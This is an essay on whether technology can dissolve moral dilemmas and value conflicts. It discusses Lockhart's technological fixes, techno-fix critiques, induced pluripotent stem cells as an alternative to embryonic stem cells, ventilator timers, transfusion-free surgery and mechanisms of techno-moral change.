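New technology can also make new values relevant. Nuclear power supplies energy reliably with lower greenhouse gas emissions, but someone has to store the waste for thousands of years, which raises the question of what is fair to future generations. Engineers are exploring new reactors and fuel cycles to deal with that problem. Prenatal tests confront parents with a new choice between continuing a pregnancy and preventing a child's suffering. Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that one can question whether developing such tests is consistent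 with Marcus's duty.

Invention cannot resolve every conflict between values. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* limits the method to values that conflict only because of what is technically possible, and not "as such". For example, a parent may want to give two children equal shares but also give a larger share to the one who worked harder. No device can help, because giving one child more is by definition unequal. Before funding a search for a new option, it therefore helps to ask whether anyone can describe an outcome that would satisfy both values. Such a description would give engineers a goal.

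Van den Hoven and colleagues think that looking for such outcomes is part of an engineer's job, and that engineers should make sure the people who use a design can do what they ought to do. They recommend *Value Sensitive Design*, a method in which designers treat moral values such as privacy and autonomy as goals from the start, just like speed or storage capacity.

### Why people often have to choose first

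People can *resolve* a dilemma by making the best choice they can once it has arisen, or *dissolve* it in advance so that it seldom arises. In the trolley problem, someone has to decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. That person can only resolve the dilemma. A railway company can dissolve it for everyone who comes later by fitting better brakes and keeping workers off tracks in use. People can also dissolve dilemmas without technology. Duelling over honour died out largely because people could take their quarrels to court and stopped admiring duellists.

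Changing the conditions that create a dilemma is slow, and people facing one often have to act within minutes or weeks. Someone already at the lever in the trolley problem can't wait for better brakes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, politicians faced many dilemmas at once and had no opportunity to prevent them, as Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021) point out in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*. Some governments had made those dilemmas more likely by cutting healthcare budgets years before. It is best to dissolve a dilemma before it arises, but few people feel any pressure to spend money on it then.

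People sometimes overlook a better option that already exists or is close at hand because someone has framed the choice badly. Ishmaev and colleagues call this a false dilemma, and their main example is the supposed choice between health and privacy. Privacy concerns led Norway, Lithuania and Germany to abandon contact-tracing apps that collected data centrally. In Europe, more people took up a simpler kind of app, which used minimal Bluetooth data and no central database to warn people that they had been near someone infected. Higher uptake does not prove that the apps slowed the virus, and Ishmaev and colleagues warn against treating such "silver bullets" as a replacement for testing, protective equipment and manual contact tracing.

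### Fewer dilemmas, fewer mistakes

Ted Lockhart, a philosopher at Michigan Technological University, had already defended technology that averts moral dilemmas on different grounds in *Technological Fixes for Moral Dilemmas* (Lockhart, 1996). He noted that critics often object to a technology because it would raise hard moral questions. If that counts against a technology, he asked, shouldn't sparing people such questions count in favour of another?

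General anaesthesia is a good example of a technical option that removed a trade-off. A 19th-century account describes surgeons repairing a dislocated hip while strong men held the patient down, until the patient screamed and passed out. According to the historian Martin Pernick, many surgical students found learning to inflict pain the hardest part of their training. For each operation, a surgeon had to judge whether the benefit was worth the agony. Anaesthesia spared surgeons that decision by letting them operate without causing such pain.

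Lockhart also gives examples from outside medicine. The miner's safety lamp, invented in the early 1800s, greatly reduced explosions, so mine managers less often had to decide when to stop searching for trapped men. The marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude, prevented shipwrecks and probably some terrible choices in overcrowded lifeboats.

He uses "dilemma" more loosely than Williams, to mean any decision in which every alternative is seriously objectionable. His argument therefore does not depend on moral residue. Even if every dilemma has one right answer, people are more likely to miss it in hard cases, or to see it and fail to act on it. The more dilemmas they face, the more often they will do wrong. A reader who doubts that duties ever truly conflict can reject the Delft argument and still accept this one.

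Suppose a surgeon makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 100 are dilemmas, and chooses wrongly in 30% of the dilemmas and 5% of the rest. That comes to 75 wrong decisions a year. If anaesthesia turns 80 of the dilemmas into ordinary decisions, the total falls to 55, even though the surgeon is no wiser or kinder than before.

Lockhart thinks people should judge technologies by looking at a whole *course of action*, meaning everything a person does over a period of time. Someone who believes morality consists of rules can score a course of action by the proportion of right acts in it. Someone who cares only about consequences can score it by the total good it is likely to do, and someone who cares about both can combine the two scores.

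### Can a wrong act be justified by the dilemmas it prevents?

Lockhart accepts that people should commit a wrong act if the best course of action begins with one. He imagines a choice between a right act that will be followed by 10,000 wrong ones and a wrong act that will be followed by 10,000 right ones. Surely, he says, it makes more moral sense to choose the wrong act.

An obvious objection is that nobody has to do those 10,000 wrong acts, so a person who can do right now and every time afterwards should do so. Lockhart replies that people know from experience that they will sometimes choose wrongly, and are often unsure what is right, so they should plan for the failures they can foresee. This reasoning is sensible when someone with a drinking problem uses it to stay away from bars, but it is more dangerous as an excuse for doing wrong, because people can then use their own expected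 weakness to justify almost anything.

Lockhart applies the idea to an imaginary epidemic. A contagious disease kills everyone who catches it, and the death is so painful that many patients ask their doctors to hasten it. Doctors and families then have to decide whether to agree. Researchers develop an effective vaccine, but it causes severe temporary discomfort, and too few people volunteer to be vaccinated for the spread to stop. The government could make vaccination compulsory. Lockhart assumes for the sake of argument that this would be wrong because it would restrict people's liberty too much. He concludes that the government might still be justified in doing it if the dilemmas it averted outweighed that wrong.

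The example is less persuasive than it looks, because a compulsory programme would also prevent a great many painful deaths. If the patients never asked anyone to hasten their deaths, doctors would face no dilemma, but the case for compulsion would be almost as strong. The argument depends mostly on preventing the deaths, and someone who thinks this justifies compulsion will probably deny that compulsion was wrong in the first place.

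If the government banned patients from discussing death with their doctors, doctors would face fewer dilemmas and make fewer mistakes, but patients would suffer just as much and have nobody to turn to. Few people would call that an improvement. Lockhart could also reject the ban, because his standard can include the patients' suffering, but he would then be rejecting it because of the suffering, and the number of dilemmas would hardly count.

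His argument also moves from one person's choices to a whole society's. It may be reasonable for a woman to do one wrong thing now to do fewer later. In the epidemic, the government wrongs the people it forces to have the injection, so that doctors and families can avoid mistakes of their own. Anyone who thinks people have rights that others may not violate, even to prevent further wrongs, will reject that exchange.

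A milder vaccine would avoid the problem, since more people would volunteer for it and the government might not need to force anyone. Anaesthesia and the safety lamp were inventions of this sort, because nobody had to do wrong to get the benefit. Lockhart's argument gives an extra reason to favour such inventions, without leading to its troubling conclusion.

Lockhart himself used it to support research into slowing human ageing. He hoped that longer lives would spare families many agonising decisions about nursing homes and expensive treatment, partly because people who had achieved their main goals would find death easier to accept. But everyone would still die, so unless people also spent less time frail or ill, longer lives would postpone those decisions without reducing the number each family faces.

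### Treating symptoms and leaving causes

The most common objection to technological fixes is that they treat the symptoms of a social problem and leave its causes alone. *The social nature of technology fixes* (Hight and Norbisrath, 2021) describes a standard case, the Washoe copper smelter in Montana. Within months of its opening in 1902, local people complained that their cattle were dying, mostly of arsenic poisoning. In 1923 the company installed a device that cut arsenic emissions to about a third of their previous level, but by some estimates the smelter still released 25 tons a day. The company sold some of the captured arsenic to makers of insecticide, who spread it to farms elsewhere, and had to store much of the rest. When the plant closed in 1981, more than 250,000 cubic yards of arsenic dust remained on the site. In 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency moved every resident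 out of a nearby community because arsenic had spread there.

Methadone is a more favourable case than the smelter's device, which moved much of the harm to other people. It is a long-acting narcotic that doctors give to people addicted to heroin. It prevents withdrawal symptoms for more than a day, which allows many patients to live fairly normal lives. Critics say that methadone leaves the real problem untouched because the patients remain addicted to a drug, but it does reduce the harm to them.

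Hight and Norbisrath conclude that technological fixes are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that the trouble comes from people who expect a device to solve a problem of human behaviour. That may be true, but it does not help anyone decide whether to build the next device. Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, also want a neutral term. They compare a technological fix, or "techno-fix", to a sticking plaster on a bleeding child. The person applying it may know exactly what caused the wound and intend to deal with the cause as well.

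In their view, people who reject every fix in advance make three mistakes. They treat past failures as proof that future fixes will fail. They forget that people with different values can reasonably disagree about whether a result is a success. They also underestimate how hard it is to change behaviour quickly, which was Weinberg's original reason for preferring engineering. All three points count against rejecting every fix, but they don't show that any particular fix is a good idea.

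Van Kempen, de Vries and de Graeff offer a more useful test in *The Moral (Un)Desirability of New Biomedical Technologies as Potential Techno‐Fixes*. They consider therapies that use stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of cell, and count such a therapy as a techno-fix only when a social problem largely caused the condition it treats. A therapy for lungs damaged by dust in badly run factories would therefore be a techno-fix, but one for an inherited disease normally would not. Whether a techno-fix is desirable depends at least on whether it draws attention to the social problem or hides it, and whether it helps or hinders the search for social solutions.

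If the lung therapy came with a public record of where each patient had worked, inspectors could use the record to find the worst factories. If factory owners instead used the therapy as a reason to delay installing ventilation, it would help people who are already ill but harm those who are not yet ill. Which of these happens depends largely on who pays for the therapy and who keeps the records.

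The objection also bears on the third line of a dilemma, "cannot do both". An invention that makes this line false removes the cause of the conflict if that cause is physics or biology, but may only hide it if the cause is other people's decisions. Hunger is a disputed case. Van den Hoven and colleagues mention the argument that the world's main problem is the distribution of food, income and land, which better crops do little to change. Sætra and Selinger agree that hunger can be seen as a matter of injustice, but they think it is not wrong to treat it as a technical problem too, as long as a technical remedy is plausible. The two views are compatible if people do not use larger harvests as an excuse to leave distribution as it is.

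### Solving problems that technology made

Critics of technology also point out that it created many of the dilemmas it prevents. Couples who learn from genetic screening that they are at risk of having a child with Tay-Sachs disease, a severe inherited disorder, can use contraception and avoid having to decide about an abortion. But that decision would not arise without prenatal diagnosis.

Lockhart answers that even if technology fixed only the problems it caused, people could still be better off overall, because it also brings other benefits. He doubts that giving up technology would let people avoid every dilemma, and he thinks giving it up would almost certainly be wrong even if it did.

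The Tay-Sachs example supports him, but it also exposes a weakness in his approach. Before prenatal diagnosis, parents faced no dilemma because they had no decision to make, but some of their children still suffered and died of the disease. If the aim were simply to have as few dilemmas as possible, helplessness would be one way to achieve that. A technology that gives people a painful choice may therefore still be an improvement, and the number of dilemmas it creates or prevents is only part of the case for or against it.

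### What people might lose without moral struggle

In *What Do We Have to Lose?*, Frank (2019) examines the worry that a life with fewer dilemmas would be morally lazy by imagining a "moral Shangri-La" in which technology makes it easy to be good. There, street lighting calms people who are about to fight, supermarkets put sustainable food at eye level, and a drug called Empathico helps people care about each victim of a distant earthquake. Frank assumes that these technologies work and promote what really is right, then asks whether people would still make moral progress, that is, discover new values or notice harms they had overlooked.

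She considers four ways in which struggle might contribute to progress. Guilt can make people reflect on how they live. Distress can push them to act, as when nurses become whistleblowers because lack of time or hospital policy keeps them from giving patients the right care. Inner conflict may also lead people to new moral ideas, such as nonviolent resistance, and may keep them from becoming complacent. The Delft argument similarly treats moral residue as a motive for invention, so inventors who removed all the residue would also remove that motive.

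Frank rejects the worry for two reasons. First, a moral Shangri-La might have no progress left to make, though she concedes that this is probably too optimistic. Her better reason is that people can make progress by other means. A doctor who gets an automatic reminder to greet patients warmly has more attention left for a harder question, such as whether a patient with mild dementia is able to refuse life-saving treatment. People who behave consistently well in one area may also notice similar cases they had ignored. Frank suggests this happened in the United States, where growing acceptance of gay, lesbian and bisexual people gradually led to more acceptance of transgender people.

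Frank shows that struggle is not necessary for progress, given her assumptions. One of these is that the technologies promote what is right, which excludes the cases in which struggle is most useful, since real designers can be wrong about morality. If a supermarket's idea of good food were mistaken, customers who felt uneasy about it would be more likely to find out than customers who felt nothing. She also leaves open whether struggle has another kind of value. Followers of Kant, for example, might say that a donation has no moral worth if a drug, rather than respect for duty, prompted it.

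Most of the technologies in Frank's Shangri-La change people's motives, whereas a baby monitor or an anaesthetic changes their options. The parent with the monitor still has to care about both the baby and the neighbours, and decide to go. The worry about lost struggle is weaker for these inventions because they give people more options without altering their moral judgement.

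## Technologies that let people keep their principles

Baby monitors and anaesthetics help people who agree about what they owe each other. An invention can also help when two groups disagree about whether a practice is wrong, if it offers another way to achieve the practice's purpose. Matthew Baum called such inventions *morally modifying technologies* in *Technological Solutions to Moral Problems* (2014), a blog post he wrote as a student fellow at Harvard Law School.

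Baum describes three features of these technologies. They leave the moral question open without favouring either side's reasons, and they make it matter less in practice whether anyone settles it. They also often work no better than the technology they replace, and sometimes worse, so people might think them redundant without their moral advantage.

The third feature explains why companies have little reason to develop these technologies. A hospital with no objection to its present machine won't pay extra for a new one that does the same job. The new machine benefits only people who object to the old one and people who were losing time or money because of the dispute. Baum therefore suggested that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, offer grants for such inventions.

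### The dispute over embryos

Baum's main example is human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any specialised cell of the body (they are *pluripotent*) and keep dividing in the laboratory for many generations. When the President's Council on Bioethics published *Alternative Sources of Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2005), scientists could get these cells only by taking apart a living embryo of 100 to 200 cells, which destroys it.

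Opponents regard destroying embryos for their cells as killing. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic organisations hold that every person has dignity from fertilisation. Supporters replied that these embryos have no nervous system, that fertility clinics were going to discard them anyway, and that the cells might lead to treatments for serious diseases. Some supporters still wanted another source of cells. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould did not regard these embryos as human lives, but wrote in 2001 that he would gladly obtain similar cells another way, "even at considerable extra time and expense". The Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Public Comment* (2026) quotes the passage, although the institute opposes abortion and rejects Gould's view of the embryo.

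President George W. Bush chose a compromise that let federal money pay for research on *cell lines* (populations of cells grown from one embryo) that existed by 9 August 2001, but not on lines from embryos destroyed later. The White House reported that the government spent more than $130 million on such research over the next six years. Opponents had to accept public spending on cells from destroyed embryos, and scientists with federal grants had to do without newer lines.

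The council, which advised Bush, then looked for ways to get the cells without destroying embryos. It examined four:

- Take living cells from embryos that have already died, much as surgeons take organs from dead donors.
- Remove a cell or two from a living embryo without killing it.
- Engineer something that produces the cells but lacks the organisation of an embryo.
- Turn ordinary body cells back into pluripotent ones.

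The first three proposals replace the old dispute with a narrower one about when an embryo is dead, how much risk people may impose on an embryo that could become a child, or whether the engineered object is really a damaged embryo. The fourth involves no embryo, and the council had no ethical objection to it, but in 2005 nobody knew how to do it. Two of the three research scientists on the 18-member council "vigorously rejected" its recommendations, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *US bioethics council suggests embryo stem cell alternatives*.

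### How Yamanaka made the cells

A year later, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University made the fourth proposal work in mice. A skin cell contains the same genes as an embryonic stem cell but uses different ones. Yamanaka guessed that a few genes keep embryonic stem cells pluripotent and could make a skin cell pluripotent too. He and Takahashi picked 24 candidate genes and used viruses to carry them into mouse cells. They had altered these cells to survive a certain drug only if a gene typical of embryonic stem cells switched on.

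With all 24 genes, some cells survived and grew into colonies. The two researchers then left out one gene at a time to see which mattered, and ended up with four: Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc. When they injected the resulting cells into mice, the cells grew into many kinds of tissue. In 2007 they did the same with skin cells from human adults. Cells made this way are called *induced pluripotent stem cells*, or iPS cells. The first method converted only a tiny fraction of the cells and left extra genes in them, one of which can cause cancer, so other researchers developed methods that leave no added genes behind.

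Yamanaka had a moral motive. He once looked at an embryo through a microscope and thought of his daughters. In an interview quoted by the Charlotte Lozier Institute, he recalled thinking, "We can't keep destroying embryos for our research." But his method drew on the research he hoped to replace, because he chose his candidate genes largely for their role in embryonic stem cells. The International Society for Stem Cell Research goes further and says that iPS cells would not exist without research on human embryonic stem cells. That is hard to prove, since the 2006 work used mouse cells, though researchers did judge human iPS cells against human embryonic stem cells.

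### Whether researchers switched

NIH's *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2020) show funding for embryonic stem cell research rising, which suggests that iPS cells did not simply replace embryonic ones. The figures are in millions of dollars, and a project that used both kinds of cell can count in both columns.

| Fiscal year | Human embryonic stem cells | Human iPS cells |
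|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 206 | 335 |
| 2017 | 252 | 382 |
| 2018 | 278 | 468 |
| 2019 | 306 | 563 |

In three years, support for iPS research grew by about two thirds and support for embryonic research by nearly half. The Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Trends Show More Federal Funds Awarded to Non-Embryonic Stem Cell Research* puts embryonic funding at $120 million, excluding economic stimulus money, in 2009, the year President Obama lifted Bush's restrictions. NIH spending on embryonic stem cell research therefore more than doubled in the decade after scientists found a substitute. It has roughly levelled off since 2019, while iPS funding has kept growing (NIH, 2026).

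Publications followed a similar course. Kobold, Guhr and colleagues (2015), in *Human Embryonic and Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Research Trends*, examined about 3,400 papers from 2008 to 2013 and found that work on both kinds of cell was expanding. Researchers who used both often treated the embryonic cells as the standard for comparison, though in a shrinking share of papers.

The move away from embryonic cells is clearer in medicine. In *History and current status of clinical studies using human pluripotent stem cells*, Kobold, Bultjer and colleagues (2023) observed a switch towards iPS cells from 2018. A search of two trial registries in June 2024 returned 164 results for iPS cells and 73 for embryonic ones (*Comparative analysis of regulations and studies on stem cell therapies*). Such searches can include studies that never put the cells into a patient. For *Pluripotent stem-cell-derived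 therapies in clinical trial*, Kirkeby, Main and Carpenter (2025) checked more strictly by contacting the organisers of each trial. They found 116 approved trials of treatments made from either kind of cell, with more than 1,200 patients treated. reNEW, the research centre where Kirkeby works, reported in its summary *Clinical trials using human pluripotent stem cells worldwide* (2025) that none of those patients had developed a tumour from the cells.

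Scientists may have switched to iPS cells as much for convenience as for moral reasons. They can make iPS cells from a patient and study that patient's disease in a dish. In principle, they can also treat patients with their own cells, which the immune system should not reject, but most of the clinical studies in Kobold's database used cells from donors. Baum's third feature fits this case poorly, because iPS cells turned out to be better for some purposes and worse for others.

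### A substitute as an argument for a ban

In April 2025, 29 members of Congress asked President Trump to stop federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. In a letter quoted in the Columbian-Progress, they wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'spare human being'" for such experiments. In the press release *Embryo-destroying research funds are better spent on existing, effective, and ethical treatments*, Smith (2025) cites the existence of other treatments as part of the case against the funding.

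In January 2026, NIH stopped approving new embryonic stem cell lines for federally funded research and asked the public where newer technologies could replace them. The 503 lines already approved remained available, according to its press release. That month the agency also stopped funding research on human fetal tissue. The biologist Lawrence Goldstein called this "a political decision, not a scientific one", according to Scientific American.

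When the comment period closed in April, the Charlotte Lozier Institute urged NIH to stop funding all embryonic stem cell research. It argued that iPS cells had given scientists an acceptable source of pluripotent cells. It also argued that many Americans might refuse treatments made from embryonic stem cells, as some refused COVID-19 vaccines linked to cells from aborted fetuses. In a letter published by Grassley (2026), members of Congress asked NIH to close its registry of approved lines and permanently end applications for new ones. The Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026) described the letter as reviving a debate after nearly two decades of inaction.

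Bargaining theory helps to explain the timing. Before 2006, a ban would have meant giving up research on human pluripotent cells. Opponents can now argue that patients would lose little from a ban, so they have less reason to accept a compromise such as Bush's. The new option strengthened their bargaining position, much as the desalination plant strengthened one region's position in the reservoir example.

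Scientists dispute that little would be lost. The ISSCR replied that researchers still need embryonic cells as a benchmark for iPS cells, and that treatments made from embryonic cells had reached phase III trials, the last large tests before approval, for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a form of epilepsy. A company that changed the source of its cells at that stage would probably have to repeat much of the testing. The society also pointed out that federal money cannot pay for destroying embryos, so ending the funding "would not save a single embryo". That reply does not address the objection of people who don't want their taxes to support research on cells obtained by killing. FASEB (2026), a federation of biological research societies, took a middle position, proposing more investment in alternatives and criteria for when scientists need a new embryonic line.

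Baum predicted part of this correctly. iPS cells changed nobody's view of the embryo, and the question came to matter less in the laboratory. Applications for new lines declined, and NIH approved its last new line in December 2023. But the two sides now argue about whether iPS cells are a good enough substitute. That is partly a scientific question, and each side has a moral or professional reason to prefer one answer.

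### Eggs, sperm and embryo models

iPS cells also made new things possible that trouble some of the people who welcomed them. In 2016, Japanese researchers turned skin cells from mice into iPS cells, turned those into eggs, and bred healthy pups. For human patients, iPS cells would suit this purpose better than embryonic ones, because the children would be genetically related to the patient and not to a destroyed embryo.

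In *While Bioethics Fiddles*, Foht objects that a plentiful supply of eggs would lead clinics to create far more embryos, select among them and discard the rest. It would also help scientists who want eggs for cloning or gene-editing experiments. If Foht is right, a technique that many people valued for sparing embryos could cause more of them to be destroyed. Foht also fears that parents would come to see children as products. This objection would remain even if clinics discarded no embryos.

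Embryo models let scientists study early development without an egg, a sperm or an embryo from a clinic, but they raise a different problem. In 2021, an Australian-led team reprogrammed human skin cells and grew them into clusters that resembled a blastocyst, an embryo about five days old. The more closely a model resembles a real embryo, the more useful it is for research, and the harder it is to explain why scientists may destroy the model but not the embryo. People who hold that human dignity begins at fertilisation also have to decide what to think of something that develops like an embryo without fertilisation. The ISSCR's guidelines forbid anyone to transfer a human embryo model to a womb, but they leave open whether the model is itself an embryo.

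### The cells that prompted Baum's post

The same week that Baum wrote, Haruko Obokata, of the RIKEN institute in Kobe, Japan, and her colleagues announced an even simpler method in *Nature*. They reported that they had made cells from week-old mice pluripotent without adding genes, by stressing the cells, for example in a weak acid bath. They called the results STAP cells, for "stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency".

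Opponents of embryo research were hopeful but cautious. Public Discourse (2014), an online journal, saw "real promise" if the method worked on human cells, but noted that it worked up to ten times less well on cells from month-old mice. It also raised the question of whether the acid bath might produce something close to an embryo, since Obokata's team had reported that the cells could form placenta as well as body tissue.

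Other laboratories could not repeat the experiment. RIKEN investigators found Obokata guilty of misconduct, and *Nature* retracted the papers in July 2014, about five months after publishing them. Investigators later concluded that the supposed STAP cells, celebrated as an alternative to embryonic stem cells, almost certainly came from mouse embryonic stem cells that had contaminated the samples.

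The failure of STAP cells did little damage to Baum's argument, because iPS cells already existed and other teams had reproduced Yamanaka's mouse results within about a year. But a government that cut embryonic research in February 2014 because of STAP cells would have learned by July that it had given up a working method for one that didn't work. A promised work-around can also reduce the pressure on politicians to compromise for as long as people believe in it. It is safer to keep the old option open until independent laboratories have made the new one work and researchers know which of the old option's uses it covers.

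### A timer on the ventilator

Many authorities on Orthodox Jewish law hold that a doctor may sometimes decline to start a treatment that would only prolong a patient's dying, but may not stop one that is keeping the patient alive. A doctor who knows that nobody may switch a ventilator off later therefore has a reason not to switch it on, even when a few days of breathing support might save the patient.

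Israel's Dying Patient Act of 2005 distinguishes between stopping treatment and not starting it. It forbids doctors to stop continuous treatment, such as ventilation, but in certain conditions lets them respect a dying patient's wish not to begin another round of cyclical treatment, such as dialysis. The committee that prepared the law, led by the physician and rabbi Avraham Steinberg, proposed putting ventilators on timers, with an alarm to warn staff before the machine stopped. Staff would normally reset the timer, but if the patient had asked to die without further treatment, they could let the ventilator stop. They would then be declining to start a new cycle of treatment rather than stopping one in progress.

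Whether the timer respects the principle or evades it depends on what the principle forbids. If it forbids the act of withdrawing treatment, the timer makes that act unnecessary. If it forbids intending a patient's death, a doctor who leaves the timer alone may have the same intention as one who withdraws treatment. People who see no moral difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment will find the device pointless, but they lose nothing by it, since the patient's wish prevails either way.

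Baum describes timed ventilators as if hospitals already had them. Israel's law permitting them took effect in December 2006, but years later hospitals were still not using the timers routinely. Approval by the law and by religious authorities does not guarantee that hospitals will adopt a technical solution.

### Surgery without transfusion

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids blood transfusions, even to save a life. Baum's example is a machine that collects the blood a patient loses during surgery and returns it. Some Witnesses, but not all, accept this if the blood stays in a continuous circuit with their body. Surgeons also treat anaemia before the operation with iron and hormones, use drugs that reduce bleeding, and take smaller blood samples for tests.

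*Outcome of Patients Who Refuse Transfusion After Cardiac Surgery* (Pattakos, Koch and colleagues, 2012) compared 322 Jehovah's Witnesses with 322 similar patients who received transfusions. All had heart surgery at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio between 1983 and 2011. One year later, 95% of the Witnesses were alive, against 89% of the others. The Witnesses also had fewer heart attacks in hospital (0.3% against 2.8%) and needed fewer second operations for bleeding. After 20 years, survival was nearly the same, at 34% for the Witnesses and 32% for the others.

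These results show that carefully chosen and prepared patients can do well without transfusion, even in major surgery. They do not prove that transfusion harmed the other patients. Surgeons probably turned away some Witnesses who were too likely to bleed, and patients who received blood may have needed it because their operations went badly.

When blood loss is severe, the conflict is as serious as it was before surgeons learned to save blood. In *Mortality and morbidity in patients with very low postoperative Hb levels who decline blood transfusion*, Carson, Noveck and colleagues (2002) found that the risk of death depended on how far a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, had fallen after surgery. None of the patients with a level between 7.1 and 8 grams per decilitre died, though that is well below normal, but about a third of those with a level between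 4.1 and 5 grams did. A Jehovah's Witness who loses that much blood in a car crash must still choose between accepting a transfusion and risking death. If the patient is a child whose parents refuse a transfusion, the doctor must still choose between respecting their refusal and protecting the child's life.

Other patients have benefited too, because hospitals can use the same methods on people who don't object to transfusion. This spares them its risks and saves donated blood for those who need it most. Large trials have found that most patients do about as well when doctors wait for haemoglobin to fall further before giving blood. Witnesses' refusals gave surgeons an early reason to find out how much blood an operation needed, though there were other reasons for these changes.

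### What work-arounds cost

The legal scholar Joanna Sax raised several objections in a comment on Baum's post. Baum replied in *Limits of Technological Solutions to Moral Problems* and added the objection that paying for both the disputed technology and its replacement could delay other research. Baum answers that a moral dispute also causes delay, and that a replacement more people are willing to use may save more lives. This answer is strongest when the replacement has uses besides settling the dispute, as iPS cells and blood-saving surgery do. For a ventilator timer, resolving moral objections would have to justify almost all of the cost.

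Sax also feared that funding for work-arounds would push scientists out of a field. Baum replies that this does harm only if the old technology was better in some way. His example is a "lung on a chip", a small device with human lung cells growing on it that might replace some animal experiments. If the chip predicts a drug's effects at least as well as those experiments do, nobody loses when researchers stop using animals for that purpose. He concedes that people who don't understand a chip's limits may stop funding animal research that it cannot replace. The ISSCR accuses its opponents of a similar mistake about iPS cells.

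The Bush years suggest that scientists do not always leave. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) reported in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* that the United States kept up its high contribution to embryonic stem cell research over the decade, although they noted that others read the publication figures as a sign of decline. Bush's rule did not restrict private or state funding, so American scientists could use that money to continue. A ban that covered all funding might have had a much larger effect.

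Sax also worried that politicians and voters would gain too much control over science. Baum proposes that committees that include many scientists award the grants, and adds that taxpayers are entitled to a say in what they pay for. Such a committee can judge whether a new device works, but it has less influence over what happens next. In 2026, for example, members of Congress and the head of an agency were deciding whether the old method should keep its funding.

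The hardest objection is that requiring scientists to develop a work-around whenever a group dislikes something would let any group hold up research. Baum replies that science should have limits, and cites the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. But nearly everyone now condemns that study, so it is a poor guide to handling objections that most people reject. Baum also suggests that private foundations could pay for work-arounds, which would add to the total money for research. This is a better answer, since a group that pays for its own alternative takes nothing from anyone else.

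Whether objectors gain a veto depends mainly on what happens to the original technology. The members of Congress who praise iPS cells want the government to stop supporting research on embryonic stem cells. Jehovah's Witnesses, by contrast, asked surgeons to operate on them without transfusions but left other patients free to have them.

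## Technologies that changed behaviour and then morals

Some inventions have changed how people behave, and later what they think is right. A conflict between two values can then end because one of them has weakened, even though nobody found a way to satisfy both. Heart surgery without transfusion, by contrast, leaves a Jehovah's Witness's beliefs about blood unchanged.

### Six ways technology changes morals

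In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe six ways technology changes what people believe to be good or right. They take no position on whether what is actually right also changes.

Technology changes behaviour most obviously by giving people new options. Someone invited to one friend's birthday party and another's retirement party on the same evening may have to choose between them, but with a car they can go to both. The car removes the conflict, but the guest can no longer use the excuse that the journey was impossible. A new option for one person can also take one away from another. When a court orders a driver to fit an alcohol interlock, which stops a drunk driver from starting the car, the court gains a way to enforce the law and the driver loses a choice, so the conflict is settled in the court's favour.

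Technology also changes how easy or risky it is for people to use the options they already have. Anonymous accounts let people insult strangers with little risk to themselves. Camera phones make it riskier for a girl from a strict religious community to break its rules in private, which helps the community enforce its values without persuading her. Sometimes people learn the full extent of a technology's harms only after they have adopted it. Many who once saw nothing wrong with frequent long-haul flights now have doubts because of climate change.

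Three of the mechanisms concern relationships. Technology lets people form new relationships, so a gay teenager in a conservative village can find friends elsewhere and move to a city, while the villagers keep their views. It changes what people expect of each other, as when smartphones led employers to expect quick replies in the evening. It also changes who has power over whom. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salespeople used to lie to customers and rush them into buying. Once customers could compare prices online and hang up, they had a better fallback position, and salespeople became more honest.

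Finally, a technology can change morals by changing how people perceive something. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that ultrasound images led parents to see a fetus as a separate being and a possible patient. The images probably strengthened the belief of people who already thought of the fetus as an unborn child. Others might see a patient whose suffering an abortion could prevent, so the same images can make two people disagree more about abortion.

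Danaher and Sætra's examples suggest which of these mechanisms can end value conflicts, though they do not ask this question. New options and new relationships can end a conflict because one person can often gain a choice without anyone else losing one. Lower costs can also end a conflict if the cost caused it. Shifts in power and expectations mostly decide which side gets its way, or who does the extra work. A change in perception affects the values themselves, and may settle a conflict or deepen it.

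### How ventilators created a dilemma

Before mechanical ventilators, a patient whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped. A ventilator can keep the heart beating and the organs healthy for some time after the brain has failed. Surgeons could now transplant organs that would once have been useless, but people first had to decide whether doctors should be allowed to keep a body on a ventilator for that purpose. They also had to decide whether the donor was dead, because removing a living patient's heart would kill the patient.

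In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat the permanent loss of brain function as death. Danaher and Sætra report that most ethicists came to accept ventilating patients for the sake of organ donation, preferably with the patient's prior consent. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to them, adds that technology can change moral concepts, and brain death is a good example. The ventilator created a conflict between the duty to save the recipient and the duty not to kill the donor, and people ended it with a new definition of death instead of a new device.

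Anyone who rejects the definition still sees a clash. Some Orthodox Jews, for instance, hold that a person is alive as long as their heart beats. New Jersey therefore forbids doctors from declaring a patient dead on the basis of brain function if doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs.

### Contraception and the cost of sex

In 1900, only 6% of unmarried women in the United States had sex before marriage, and a century later three quarters did, according to Greenwood and Guner's *Social Change* (2009). The two economists attribute the rise mainly to a fall in the risks of sex. Without contraception, a sexually active woman has a more than 85% chance of becoming pregnant within a year. Danaher and Sætra, drawing on the economists' work, say that effective contraception cuts this to less than 5%.

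Suppose an unwanted pregnancy would do a woman 100 points of harm, counting money, health and disgrace. If a year's relationship carries an 85% risk of pregnancy, the expected harm is 85 points, so she will avoid the relationship unless it is worth more than that to her. At a 5% risk, the expected harm is 5 points. She wants intimacy and wants to avoid pregnancy as much as before, but she no longer has to give up much of one for the other.

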